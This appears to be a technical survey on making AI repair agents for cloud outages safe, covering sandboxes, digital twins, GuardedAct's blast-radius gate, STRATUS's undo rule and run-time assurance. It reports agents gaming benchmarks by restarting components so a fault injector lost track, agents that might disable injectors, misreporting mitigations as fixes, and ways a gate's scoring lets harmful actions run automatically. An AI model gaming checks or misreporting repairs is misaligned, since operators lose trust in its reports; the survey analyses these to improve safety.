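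An isolated sandbox contains the damage from a bad change without imitating the whole system. Microsoft added one to Azure Front Door, the service that directs internet traffic to its customers' applications, after an outage on 29 October 2025. A faulty configuration had passed the health checks at every stage of its rollout because the crash came later, in a background clean-up task. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes the sandbox, an isolated process on every server called "Food Taster". It loads each configuration before the live processes do, and finishes all the work before reporting a result. Because it handles no customer traffic, customers don't notice if it crashes, but it also can't detect a configuration that loads properly and then slows down under load.

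To test option A, the revert, in a sandbox, the shop could start one extra copy of the payment service with the earlier configuration, send it no customer traffic, and have it run a harmless query on the payment database. The query would fail if the configuration contained an out-of-date database password, a fault that a dry run would miss.

### Stand-ins for outside services

A copy of the shop can't include its bank. Uber suggests replacing a bank's payment gateway with a stand-in during tests, or using the bank's own test gateway if it has one. Either prevents real transfers, but a stand-in that always approves payments immediately won't show what happens when the bank is slow.

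Stand-ins for cloud services are getting much easier to build. In November 2026 Amazon released AWS Emulator, which imitates AWS services on an engineer's own computer. AI agents wrote all of it. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which an agent wrote tests, corrected them until they passed on the real AWS, and then built an imitation that passed the same tests. The first version of one service took 15 minutes.

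Tests of that kind show that the imitation answers the tested requests correctly, but they provide much less evidence about capacity and timing. AWS's *DynamoDB local usage notes* describe an older downloadable version of DynamoDB as suitable only for development and testing. That version differs from the live service in its handling of regions, accounts and the settings for how much traffic a table can take. MiniStack is another AWS emulator, and its *Known limitations* lists things that a single local program can't simulate, including real packet routing and the spread of DNS changes. A repair to a DNS record, like the one AWS needed in October 2025, would be hard to rehearse on MiniStack.

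### How GuardedAct simulates a repair

GuardedAct, the system in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combines a simulator with a rule for deciding which repairs may run without a person. A language model receives a diagnosis, a map of service dependencies and recent telemetry. It returns a ranked list of actions, each with a target and one of five types: restart a service, drain it, shift its traffic elsewhere, limit its incoming requests, or roll back its configuration.

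The simulator consists of stubs, small stand-in programs connected in the same pattern as the real services. Each stub replays the last five minutes of its service's telemetry. GuardedAct applies a candidate action to the target's stub and calculates the effects on the other stubs over 60 simulated seconds.

A service counts as degraded whenever its error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher than before the action, or its 99th-percentile response time, the time within which 99% of requests finish, is more than 50% longer. GuardedAct then calculates the blast radius of action a:

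B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a).

Here p(s | a) is the share of the 60 seconds during which service s is degraded, and w(s) is the service's request rate, scaled between 0 and 1. The sum covers services within three steps of the target on the dependency map. In a pilot study, effects on services further away made up less than 2% of the total.

Suppose a restart degrades the busiest service, which has a weight of 1, for 15 seconds, and a service with half as much traffic for 30 seconds. The blast radius, with time in minutes, is 1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as degrading the busiest service alone for 30 seconds.

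Weighting by traffic can underrate important services. If the shop's payment service gets 2% as many requests as its product catalogue, losing payments for the whole minute adds only 0.02 to the blast radius, while slowing the catalogue for three seconds adds 0.05. The shop would do better to weight each service by how much it matters to the business.

### Why the score needs an absolute limit

GuardedAct combines the blast radius with an estimate of how easily the action can be undone:

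RC = 1 − (B / Bmax)(1 − r).

RC stands for rollback confidence. Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidates in the same incident, and r is a reversibility score between 0 and 1. An action runs automatically if its RC is at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person. The r scores come from 30 past recoveries labelled by hand. Each type of action has a single score, so restarting a database counts as no harder to undo than restarting a service that stores no data. Dai and colleagues' learned estimates can distinguish such cases.

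For a restart, r is 0.10, so the action passes if 1 − 0.9 × (B / Bmax) ≥ 0.6. That requires B / Bmax to be at most 0.44. The same calculation gives a limit for each type:

| Action | r | Largest B / Bmax that runs automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back configuration | 0.90 | No limit |
| Limit incoming requests | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Drain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.44 |

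Bmax depends on the other candidates, so when the model adds one much more harmful candidate, the others look safer. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 2 and is the worst candidate. Its B / Bmax is 1, its RC is 0.10, and a person has to review it. If the model also proposes draining a much busier service, with a blast radius of 10, B / Bmax for the restart falls to 0.2, its RC rises to 0.82, and it runs automatically, even though it would do the same damage as before.

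The scoring can also wrongly make a harmless restart wait for a person. If the restart is the only candidate and has any blast radius, it is also the worst candidate, so it scores 0.10.

A configuration rollback always passes because its RC can't fall below 0.90, even if the simulation shows it degrading every service in the sum for the full minute. An action that can be undone can still harm customers while it is in force.

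A safety gate therefore needs an absolute limit as well. The shop could refuse to run any action automatically if its blast radius is above 0.5, whatever its RC. GuardedAct already labels each action as low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with results from 50 past incidents, but its published decision rule uses only the RC. Adding "and the label is not high" to that rule would stop one bad candidate from changing the decision on another.

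### What the GuardedAct experiment found

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* tests GuardedAct on the social-network application from DeathStarBench, a collection of test applications. The application runs as 30 Kubernetes pods (groups of containers). The experiment tests each method 100 times on each of five types of fault: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a bad setting and irregular network delays.

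The first comparison method lets a language model write a repair and run it immediately. The second is a runbook with a fixed action for each fault, and the third restricts the model to typed actions but skips the rehearsal.

| Method | Trials recovered | Collateral damage | Actions sent to people | Mean time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model output | 64% | 25.6% | 0% | 59.6 s |
| Runbook | 66% | 19.8% | 0% | 60.0 s |
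| Typed actions | 78% | 14.2% | 0% | 52.6 s |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% | 61.4 s |

A trial counts as recovered if the application is healthy within five minutes. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that the repair degraded. If there were 20 such services, running the model's output directly would degrade about five in an average trial, and using GuardedAct would degrade about one.

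The list of typed actions cut collateral damage by 11.4 percentage points, more than half of the total reduction. The rehearsal and the gate cut it by another 9.0 points. The runbook's poor result is surprising, since there were only five faults and its designers knew them all in advance. A carefully tested runbook would probably have performed better.

GuardedAct's 87.4% recovery rate almost certainly includes trials in which a person reviewed the repair. If each trial needed one action, GuardedAct acted on its own in at most 65% of trials, so trials with human review account for at least 22 percentage points of the recovery rate. The results seem to leave out the time those reviews took. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer than typed actions alone, and the simulation accounts for 8.2 of those seconds. That leaves 0.6 seconds for human review, which could take many minutes in a real outage.

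Operators can change the RC threshold. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the rate of harm from 12% to under 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%. The paper recommends a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70. Across that range, recovery fell from 90% to 82%, the share sent to people rose from 28% to 50%, and harm stayed below 4%. That harm rate doesn't match the 5.2% collateral damage at a threshold of 0.6, so the two figures probably measure different things.

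Removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, even though a very lenient threshold of 0.3 gave the highest recovery. At 0.3, the formula blocks only restarts and drains that are close to the worst candidate in their incident, so these few actions may cause most of the failures. The memory leak results are consistent with this, as direct model output damaged 35% of healthy services by restarting a service that three others depended on.

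### Repairs that look harmless in simulation

GuardedAct's gate measures whether an action is likely to do damage, but not whether it will fix the fault. Suppose the shop's agent misdiagnoses a payment failure and tries to restart the service that sends marketing emails. Almost nothing depends on that service, so the blast radius is close to 0 and the RC is close to 1. The restart runs at once, and payments stay down. The paper acknowledges this weakness and leaves the effect of poor diagnoses to future work.

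A rehearsal can test whether a repair works if the copy contains the fault. *COHORT* (2026) tests defences against network attacks this way. It applies a defence to an emulated network, replays the attack, and counts the defence as successful only if it disrupts the attack and legitimate connections still work. The second condition is needed because unplugging every machine would also stop the attack. For the shop, the equivalent would be to load the faulty configuration into a replica, confirm that payments time out, and then try the revert. If payments don't time out in the replica, the configuration may not be the cause, or the replica may lack something else the fault depends on.

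The dependency map is another weak point, because GuardedAct assumes it is complete. If the map omits the link between the refunds page and the payment database, the simulator will show the refunds page working normally after the database stops. A replica that runs the real programs would reveal the link if it included the refunds page.

Like Dai and colleagues' 60-second test, the simulated minute misses slow effects, such as another program putting the shop's faulty setting back. Azure's staged checks missed the crash for a similar reason. Microsoft responded by forcing the delayed work to finish during the check, which is more reliable than guessing how long to wait. This works only for tasks that engineers know about and can trigger early.

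The evidence for GuardedAct comes from one application with five kinds of fault, and the paper calls for tests on industrial systems. Its results compare complete repair methods, so they don't show how closely each predicted blast radius matched the actual damage.

### How well copies predict the live system

Studies of repair agents rarely check the copy against the original system. Gao and colleagues ran their final evaluation on the same replica that they used for rehearsals, so their results don't show that the commands would work on a live network. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses a digital twin to avoid mistakes such as quarantining a network's only DNS server, but gives no figures for the twin's accuracy. Research on networks and video streaming provides better evidence of how well a copy matches the original.

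do Amaral and Sofia (2026), in *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments*, compared a twin with a real Wi-Fi network of five small computers. They measure the error at a given percentile p as

Eₚ = (twin's value − real value) / real value.

The median round trip took 22.7 milliseconds in the twin and 22.3 in the real network, an error of about 2%. At the 95th percentile, it took 26.8 milliseconds in the twin and 232.6 in the real network, so the twin's figure was 88% too low. The twin's median speed for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, was also 49% too low. The two sets of measurements come from different weeks, so changes in the Wi-Fi network may explain part of the gap. But the tool that added delays to the twin couldn't produce the occasional spikes of several seconds that occurred in the real network.

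Rare delays matter a great deal for repairs. If a service has a 200-millisecond timeout, at least 5% of round trips would exceed it in the real network, but very few would in the twin. Because timeouts trigger retries, a twin that reproduces the median delay perfectly could still fail to reproduce a metastable failure.

Simulators that replay recorded telemetry can also give wrong results because the repair may change the conditions that were recorded. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with software that chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of an online video. The recordings contain viewers' download speeds under one version of the software. Another version may choose smaller files, which often download at lower speeds because a connection takes time to reach full speed, but an ordinary replay still assumes the recorded speeds.

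This can reverse a conclusion. A conventional replay predicted that a retuned version of the software would make videos stall at 1.34 times the rate of a rival. When Alomar and colleagues deployed it to real viewers, the rate was 0.7 times the rival's. They had tuned it with their own simulator, which estimates the underlying state of the network and recalculates the speed for each choice. The simulator needs data from an experiment that randomly assigns versions to viewers, and few operators would assign repairs at random during an outage.

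GuardedAct's stubs are open to the same error because they rely on the last five minutes of telemetry, which come from a shop where payments are failing. That recording doesn't include the surge that may follow if the repair works and customers who gave up all come back at once, or the one that may follow if the repair makes things worse and customers retry more often.

A simulator can be useful even when its predictions are only roughly right. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes SWARM, a system that simulates possible responses to faults in data-centre networks, such as disabling a faulty link or sending less traffic through it. SWARM is designed to rank the responses, which takes less precision than predicting the exact effect of each one. It draws many random samples of traffic from past statistics, so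 its ranking doesn't depend on a single recording.

In emulated networks, SWARM's choice was at most 9% worse than the best option for the most common faults, and up to 29% worse for more complicated ones. On a physical test network with two faulty links, SWARM chose the best response for one goal and came within 1% of the best for another. The worst response would have made the slowest short transfers take more than ten times as long. Ranking the options for a network of 16,000 servers took SWARM up to five minutes, compared with GuardedAct's eight seconds.

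SWARM also considers doing nothing, and chose it in more than 35% of cases of the most common type of fault. In one example, a link was corrupting about one packet in 100,000. The cloud provider's rules called for disabling it, which would have left the slowest 1% of connections with at most 3.6 megabits a second. With the link left alone, that limit was 14.2. GuardedAct doesn't have this option, so it can't detect when every candidate is worse than waiting.

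A good ranking isn't enough for a safety gate, though, because the best of three bad repairs may still be too dangerous to run. The gate also needs an absolute limit on predicted damage, which is only meaningful if the predictions are close to the real damage. Namyar and colleagues warn that their estimates may not match what operators see after a change, partly because services can react to the change by sending more requests.

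Operators therefore need to measure their twin's errors before they rely on its numbers. According to do Amaral and Sofia, they should choose an acceptable error for each measurement in advance, run the same test on the twin and the real system at the same time, and compare the slow cases as well as the typical ones. The data for this check must be separate from the data used to tune the twin.

The shop could also record the predicted blast radius of every repair it runs and compare it with the damage over the next minute. After a few dozen repairs, it would know roughly how far to trust a prediction of 0.5. But this record would cover only the repairs the gate or an engineer allowed. To find out whether the gate is right to block other repairs, the shop would have to try some of the blocked repairs on a staging copy.

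## Executing in small steps that can be undone

Some bad plans will pass every check and rehearsal, so the broker should be prepared for any plan to fail. If it saves the system's state before executing a plan, it can often restore that state if the plan makes things worse.

### The order of execution

The broker executes a plan in five steps:

1. Take an exclusive lock, so that no other repair can change the same part of the system.
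2. Record the current state of everything the plan will change.
3. Run a limited number of commands.
4. Measure the state of the system again.
5. Keep the changes if the system is no worse, or undo them if it is, and then release the lock.

Database engineers call such a unit a transaction, because either all of its changes last or none do. The broker takes the lock before recording the state because otherwise another repair could change the system in between, and undoing the plan would erase that repair. It keeps the lock until it has measured the result because otherwise it couldn't determine which of two repairs had made the system worse, and reversing the right one would be harder. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

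*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a program that can lock one service, one section of a cluster or the entire cluster, so it can repair unrelated services at the same time. The program logs the start of each plan, each completed action and the final outcome. If it crashes partway through a plan, it restarts, reads the log and either finishes the plan or reverses it.

In 30 live test incidents, an agent with unrestricted tools caused harm in 27. An agent that could only request seven typed actions through Bindschaedler's program caused none in another 30. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of being able to undo actions from the effect of limiting the agent to seven. Harm was defined as delays or errors becoming more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds, so a complete 25-second outage would not have counted.

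### Undo for people who run servers

The idea of undoing repairs long predates language-model agents. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) describe an undo system they built for e-mail server operators. An operator's mistake could destroy users' data, which left little room to experiment with different solutions.

Their system works in three stages, called rewind, repair and replay. Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and the server loses legitimate mail for an hour. The operator first rewinds the server's stored data to a snapshot from before the mistake, then corrects the filter. The system then replays its log of the mail that arrived and of what users did with their mailboxes, and the missing messages get through. Restoring a backup without the replay would lose everything that arrived during that hour.

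A replay can't change what people have already seen. If a user has read a message that the corrected filter now removes, the system puts an explanatory note in the mailbox. If a sender has received notice that a message failed, they may have acted on it, so the system doesn't deliver the message later. To avoid this problem, Brown and Patterson delay the final failure notice, typically for four hours, and send a provisional one immediately. During those hours an operator can still fix the server and deliver the message.

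A repair agent's broker could delay outside effects in the same way. For example, the shop could hold back order confirmations during a repair and send them once the recovery check passes.

### Trying a change on a small share of traffic

Undoing a bad change limits how long it lasts, and engineers can also limit how many users it reaches. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how to do this for new software. Engineers apply the change to a small part of the service, called the canary, and compare it with the rest, called the control. If a new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, it causes errors in 1% of all requests.

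When a repair is tried on only part of a system, the part that is still broken serves as the control. The shop could revert the configuration on one of its two copies of the payment service and leave the other alone. If payments then succeed through the first copy and still time out through the second, the configuration is very probably the cause. Reverting both copies at once would allow only a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker evidence because payments might have recovered for another reason, such as a drop in traffic. Google considers such comparisons risky for this reason.

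A small trial can easily miss a rare problem. If a repair breaks 1% of payments and the repaired copy handles 100 payments during the trial, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them fails. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour may not reveal them.

The comparison can also mislead if the two copies share a component. Suppose the bad configuration has caused so many retries that they overload the payment database. The unrepaired copy keeps the database overloaded, so payments through the repaired copy time out too, and the correct repair looks useless. Plan B, restarting the database, can't be tried on a small scale because the shop has only one payment database.

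### The keep-or-undo rule in STRATUS

STRATUS applies the five steps with a precise rule for keeping or undoing a plan, which Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. The rule needs a severity score, a number that says how bad the current state is:

µ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L.

Here, s is the state of the system, A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service targets (such as "99% of payments succeed"), and L is the number of unhealthy servers. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

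Suppose the shop sets the weights to 1, 5 and 10. When payments start to time out, it has five alerts, two broken targets and no unhealthy servers, so its severity is 5 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 15.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system, while the others can only read.
- **Faithful undo.** Undoing a plan restores exactly the state that the system recorded before the plan began.
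- **Bounded length.** A plan contains at most 20 commands.

To undo changes accurately, STRATUS saves the state of each object before changing it and restores these states in reverse order. If a plan raises the number of copies of a service from 2 to 4 and then to 6, STRATUS restores 4 and then 2. Restoring them in the opposite order would leave 4 copies. STRATUS also refuses commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

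The undo follows the saved list without using a language model to decide what to do. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that developers can't depend on language models to reverse failed operations, because each retry makes the context more complicated and a mistake more likely.

Chen and colleagues chose the limit of 20 after varying the total number of steps the agents could take. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved none of the test problems in 3 steps and about 54% in 10, and it improved little after 15. The limit therefore reflects how many steps the agents need. Staying within it is little assurance of safety, since a single command can delete a database.

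After running a plan, STRATUS applies this rule:

keep the changes if the system is not down and µ(after) ≤ µ(before); otherwise undo them.

### Why severity cannot rise between plans

Chen and colleagues prove by induction that whenever no plan is running, severity is no higher than it was when STRATUS first detected the failure.

At the start, the severity is b, so the claim is true. Now suppose that it is true at some later point. The next step has three possible outcomes:

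- An agent only reads telemetry. The system stays the same, so the severity is still at most b.
- STRATUS runs a plan and keeps it. By the rule, µ(after) ≤ µ(before), and µ(before) was at most b.
- STRATUS runs a plan and undoes it. By the second assumption, the system returns to its earlier state, in which the severity was at most b.

The claim therefore remains true after every step, however many plans STRATUS tries.

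Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with made-up severities for several repairs. Two of these repairs update a service's image, the packaged program that each copy runs. The agent stops all the copies, sets the new image and starts three copies.

| Repair | Severity before, during and at the end of the plan | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a server | 12, 18, 9 | Keep | 9 |
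| Update to a good image | 15, 22, 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Update to a bad image | 15, 24, 30 | Undo | 15 |

In the failed update, severity rises from 15 to 24 during the plan and reaches 30 by the end. Because the final severity is higher than the initial 15, STRATUS restores the old image and the previous number of copies, and severity returns to 15.

Severity also rises partway through the two successful repairs. STRATUS would block both if it undid a plan at the first increase, so it compares only the states before and after the whole plan.

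### What users experience during a failed plan

The proof covers the moments between plans, but customers also use the system while a plan is running. During the failed update, they face a severity of 30. STRATUS can retry nine times after the first attempt. If all ten attempts fail and each stops all payments for three minutes, payments are down for 30 minutes in total, even though the severity between attempts never exceeds 15.

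Limiting the number of commands doesn't prevent this, because one command can take several minutes. The broker also needs a time limit for each plan and a limit on the number of failed plans. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes a controller that saves the state before a change, monitors performance against the service targets for the next few seconds, and reverts the change if performance gets worse. After two reverts in the same incident, it pauses the next attempt for human review.

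The proof also assumes that the system stays the same while the agents read. A real outage can get worse on its own, for example when traffic rises or a disk fills up. Severity could then exceed b without any mistake by STRATUS, so the guarantee is better understood as a limit on the damage the agents add.

The "one writer" assumption covers only STRATUS's own agents. In the shop, engineers and the program that re-applies the central configuration can also change the system. If an engineer fixes a setting while the agent's plan is running, undoing the plan could restore the old setting and erase the fix. Before restoring an earlier state, the broker should check that each object is still as the plan left it. If any object isn't, the broker should stop and page an engineer.

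### Damage that the score misses

The rule accepts a plan that leaves severity unchanged. Suppose a plan brings the shop's checkout speed back to its target but makes refunds miss theirs. The severity is still 15, so the rule keeps the plan even though it has only replaced one missed target with another.

A stricter rule could require severity to fall. That would undo plans that achieve nothing, but also plans that prepare for a later step, such as adding a spare copy before draining a faulty one. The broker could avoid this by treating both steps as one plan.

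A larger problem is damage that triggers no alert. If a repair makes the payment service record every amount in the wrong currency, payments still succeed and every component looks healthy. Chen and colleagues warn that such side effects can go unnoticed without their guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't detect them either. STRATUS reverses hidden damage only if it undoes the plan for some other reason.

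Some effects remain after an undo. The broker can restore a service's settings, but it can't unsend an e-mail, take back a payment that a bank has processed, or recover data that no longer exists anywhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restoring state may not be enough for data inside applications or for interactions with outside systems. Bindschaedler's program treats payments and messages to users as irreversible and blocks them unless an operator explicitly authorises them.

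Few systems for long-running agents can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on such agents, found some form of rollback in only 27. Methods for reversing outside effects such as payments and deletions were rarer still.

Undo also needs a working control plane. If a plan breaks the API server, the broker may have a perfect record of the earlier state but no way to restore it. In the AWS outage of October 2025, a deleted DNS record similarly left the automation unable to apply another plan. The rule gives a total outage infinite severity, which guarantees a decision to undo, but the undo may still fail.

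### Plans A, B and C under the rule

For plan A, the broker records that the payment service is using configuration version 42, applies version 41 and measures again. If payments recover and all alerts clear, severity falls from 15 to 0 and the broker keeps the change. If nothing improves, severity stays at 15 and the broker, following the rule literally, keeps a useless revert. It is more sensible to return to the original state before trying another plan, as STRATUS did in the experiments.

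Plan A is a rollback, and rollbacks can fail. Suppose version 42 switched on compression for stored payment records. Version 41 can't read the compressed records, so reverting to it would cause new errors. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies changes to how programs store or exchange data as the most common reason a rollback is impossible.

Engineers can avoid the problem by making such a change in two phases. They first deploy a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one. Once every server has it, they deploy a version that writes the new format. They can then go back one version safely, but not two, because the original version can't read the new records. The shop's broker should therefore track which earlier versions are still safe to restore.

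AWS tests whether a new version can be rolled back by installing it on about half of the servers in a test environment, then on the rest, and then rolling it back in the same stages. DynamoDB's engineers, quoted by Willison (2022), also test a rollback before each deployment, because the rolled-back state may differ from the original one.

Plan B restarts the payment database. While it restarts, refunds fail too, which adds one alert and one broken target and raises severity from 15 to 21. If the restart works, severity falls to 0 and the broker keeps the change, but the score doesn't count any payments that the restart interrupted. If it doesn't work, undoing it doesn't help, because the broker can restore the database's settings but not the payments that were in progress. The assumption of faithful undo is therefore false for this plan.

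Plan C, which deletes the database's storage and recreates it, should never run, because STRATUS rejects destructive actions that it can't reverse. If it did run, the rule might well allow its changes to stay, because the new, empty database would accept payments, the alerts would clear, and severity would fall to 0.

The broker could make plan C reversible by detaching the old storage and keeping it. But the empty database would then record new payments, and switching back would lose those records unless the shop merged the two databases. Replaying the requests, as Brown and Patterson did with e-mail, could charge customers twice.

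### Why undo helps the agent succeed

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud failures. They ran STRATUS with GPT-4o and compared the full system with two reduced versions.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Mean time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 s |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 s |
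| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 s |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, while retrying with undo solved seven more. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 13 problems, but the difference is large.

Undo lets each new attempt start from the original failure. Without it, the agent has to repair both the original fault and any damage from its earlier attempts. The telemetry also becomes harder to interpret, because some of the symptoms come from the agent's own changes.

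Suppose each attempt starts from the original state and has a 15.4% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.846¹⁰, or about 81%. If each failed attempt instead halves the next one's chance of success, that figure falls to about 28%. Real attempts aren't independent and some problems are much harder than others, but the measured results of 69% and 23% show a similar gap.

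Retries also let an agent recover from a wrong diagnosis, because a failed repair is evidence against the diagnosis it was based on. In later tests with a newer model, Clark and colleagues found that STRATUS averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one, and still repaired 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed.

Retries take time. The full system took about 13.5 minutes per problem, and an engineer who knew the system might have been faster. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test in which several faults overlap, shows how slow trial and error can be. In two of its runs, an agent had to roll back a bad image. One agent did so three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. The other identified the right service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a third change that a policy blocked. It tried the rollback only two minutes before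 the test was due to remove the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

### Checking that the system has recovered

An agent that can retry also needs a rule for when to stop. STRATUS stops only if the original alert has cleared, sample user requests succeed, and components such as containers and storage volumes are healthy.

Each part can catch problems that the others miss. In one AIOpsLab problem, a container was running the wrong program. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 sample requests failed, so STRATUS kept looking, found the wrong program and replaced it. The next 120 requests all succeeded. The component check, in turn, would find that one of two copies is down, which users may not notice.

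An agent can still pass all three parts without repairing the cause. If a program slowly uses up its memory, restarting it clears the alert, lets users' requests succeed again and makes the component healthy until the memory fills up again. Restarting may be a reasonable mitigation, but if the agent reports that it has fixed the fault, engineers may stop looking for the cause.

STRATUS benefited from restarts in ITBench, another collection of test failures. It solved 9 of the 18 repair problems, eight of them by restarting the failing components one by one until the fault disappeared. The program that injected the faults had targeted particular copies of a component and didn't detect their replacements, so the new copies ran without the fault. A real misconfiguration or hardware defect would usually survive a restart. STRATUS solved only one of the other ten problems.

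On ITBench, STRATUS solved 50% of the problems both with and without undo, compared with 11% in a single attempt. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of difference mainly to the restarts, which left little damage to undo. Many of the agent's other mistakes, such as naming an image that didn't exist, were also easy to notice and correct on the next attempt. The AIOpsLab result therefore shows that undo can help a great deal, but not that it helps with every kind of failure.

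The restart shortcut worked partly because ITBench scores a repair mostly by whether the alerts have stopped. SREGym, the test collection by Clark and colleagues, instead checks the live system for the specific fault. It also hides the program that injects the faults, to keep an agent from finding it and switching it off.

Outside a test, nobody knows in advance which fault to check for, so the broker has to rely more on how long the service stays healthy after a repair. Odmark and colleagues can require a service to stay healthy for a set period before a repair counts as successful, so a brief improvement isn't enough. In the shop, that period would need to be longer than the ten minutes between runs of the program that re-applies the central configuration.

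Holding the lock for that long would block other repairs to the payment service. The shop could release the lock after a short check and test payments again once the configuration program has run. By then, customers will have made new payments and engineers may have changed other settings. If the second test fails, the broker must compare the current state with the saved one before deciding whether it is still safe to undo the change.

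## When an action cannot be undone

The shop's broker can restore an old configuration, but many repairs to physical systems have effects that no rollback can reverse. A plant operator who vents a tank can't put the gas back, and a thruster burn uses fuel that a spacecraft can't replace. An operator who opens a circuit breaker can close it again, but the customers behind it have already lost power.

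There may also be no time to simulate a repair first. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. GuardedAct would have needed most of that time to simulate one repair. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

### A verified controller in reserve

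*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance. A primary controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a person, a neural network or a language model, proposes each action. If a monitor predicts that the system could cross a safety limit, a fallback controller takes over. In the version called the Simplex architecture, the fallback is a complete second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify.

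*Certified Control* (2021) describes such an arrangement in the Boeing 777. The main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

The safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback, so a more complex primary controller doesn't make it harder to establish, and engineers needn't repeat it when they replace that controller. This suits language models, which change often and which nobody knows how to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex because testing and verification before deployment can't anticipate everything a learning-enabled system will encounter.

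### Calculating the switching point

The fallback has to take over while it can still prevent the damage. Suppose a reactor must stay at or below 100 °C, its temperature can rise by 2 °C per second, and the fallback needs 3 seconds to take effect. The temperature can rise by 2 × 3 = 6 °C in that time, so the system must switch to the fallback by 94 °C.

This assumes that the monitor reads the temperature continuously and exactly, and that the temperature stops rising once the fallback takes effect. If the monitor takes one reading a second, the temperature could rise another 2 °C between readings, which lowers the threshold to 92 °C. If the sensor may also read 1 °C too low, the threshold drops to 91 °C. The calculation must also use the fastest temperature rise that any permitted action could cause. If the primary controller could heat the reactor at 4 °C per second, the switch would have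 to occur by 88 °C even with perfect readings.

Checking a single threshold isn't always enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it inevitably will. With brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it would need about 125 metres to stop. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the monitor has to check speed and distance together. The safe states are those from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits.

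Engineers can calculate these states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it ends in a safe one. Simulation works better for complicated systems and changing surroundings, but it becomes less reliable the further ahead it predicts. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback.

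If the fallback controller is weak, the system must switch to it early, which leaves the primary controller little freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this for mobile robots by choosing among several fallback controllers according to the situation.

### Spacecraft safe mode

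Most spacecraft have a fallback called safe mode, which pauses the mission's work to preserve the vehicle. NASA's software engineering handbook defines a safe state as one in which the spacecraft has a stable temperature and orientation, generates at least as much power as it uses, can receive commands and transmit a signal, and needs no immediate instructions to stay healthy.

NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's practice on missions such as Voyager and Cassini. After a serious fault, the onboard software stops the planned command sequence, switches off non-essential equipment, including instruments, and points the spacecraft so that it can communicate. The software must be able to maintain this state, typically for two weeks, to give engineers on Earth time to diagnose the fault, which it doesn't attempt to do itself. If priorities conflict, protecting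 the hardware comes first, then receiving commands, then transmitting.

The practice also has rules for actions the spacecraft can't undo. Where possible, the software tries milder responses before more severe ones. If a single faulty sensor could trigger a response that uses a lot of fuel or permanently swaps a piece of hardware, the software must receive simultaneous warnings from independent detectors before it acts. Entering safe mode must itself be harmless, so that a false alarm doesn't endanger the spacecraft.

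The software must complete a critical event, such as the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit around a planet, even at some risk to the spacecraft. Entering safe mode would stop the burn, and the spacecraft could fly past the planet with no second chance to enter orbit.

Fallbacks can also fail when the system tries to switch to them. NASA reports many cases at the laboratory in which a supposedly redundant system did not switch to its backup when the primary failed. Engineers therefore have to test the switching mechanism as well as the backup controller.

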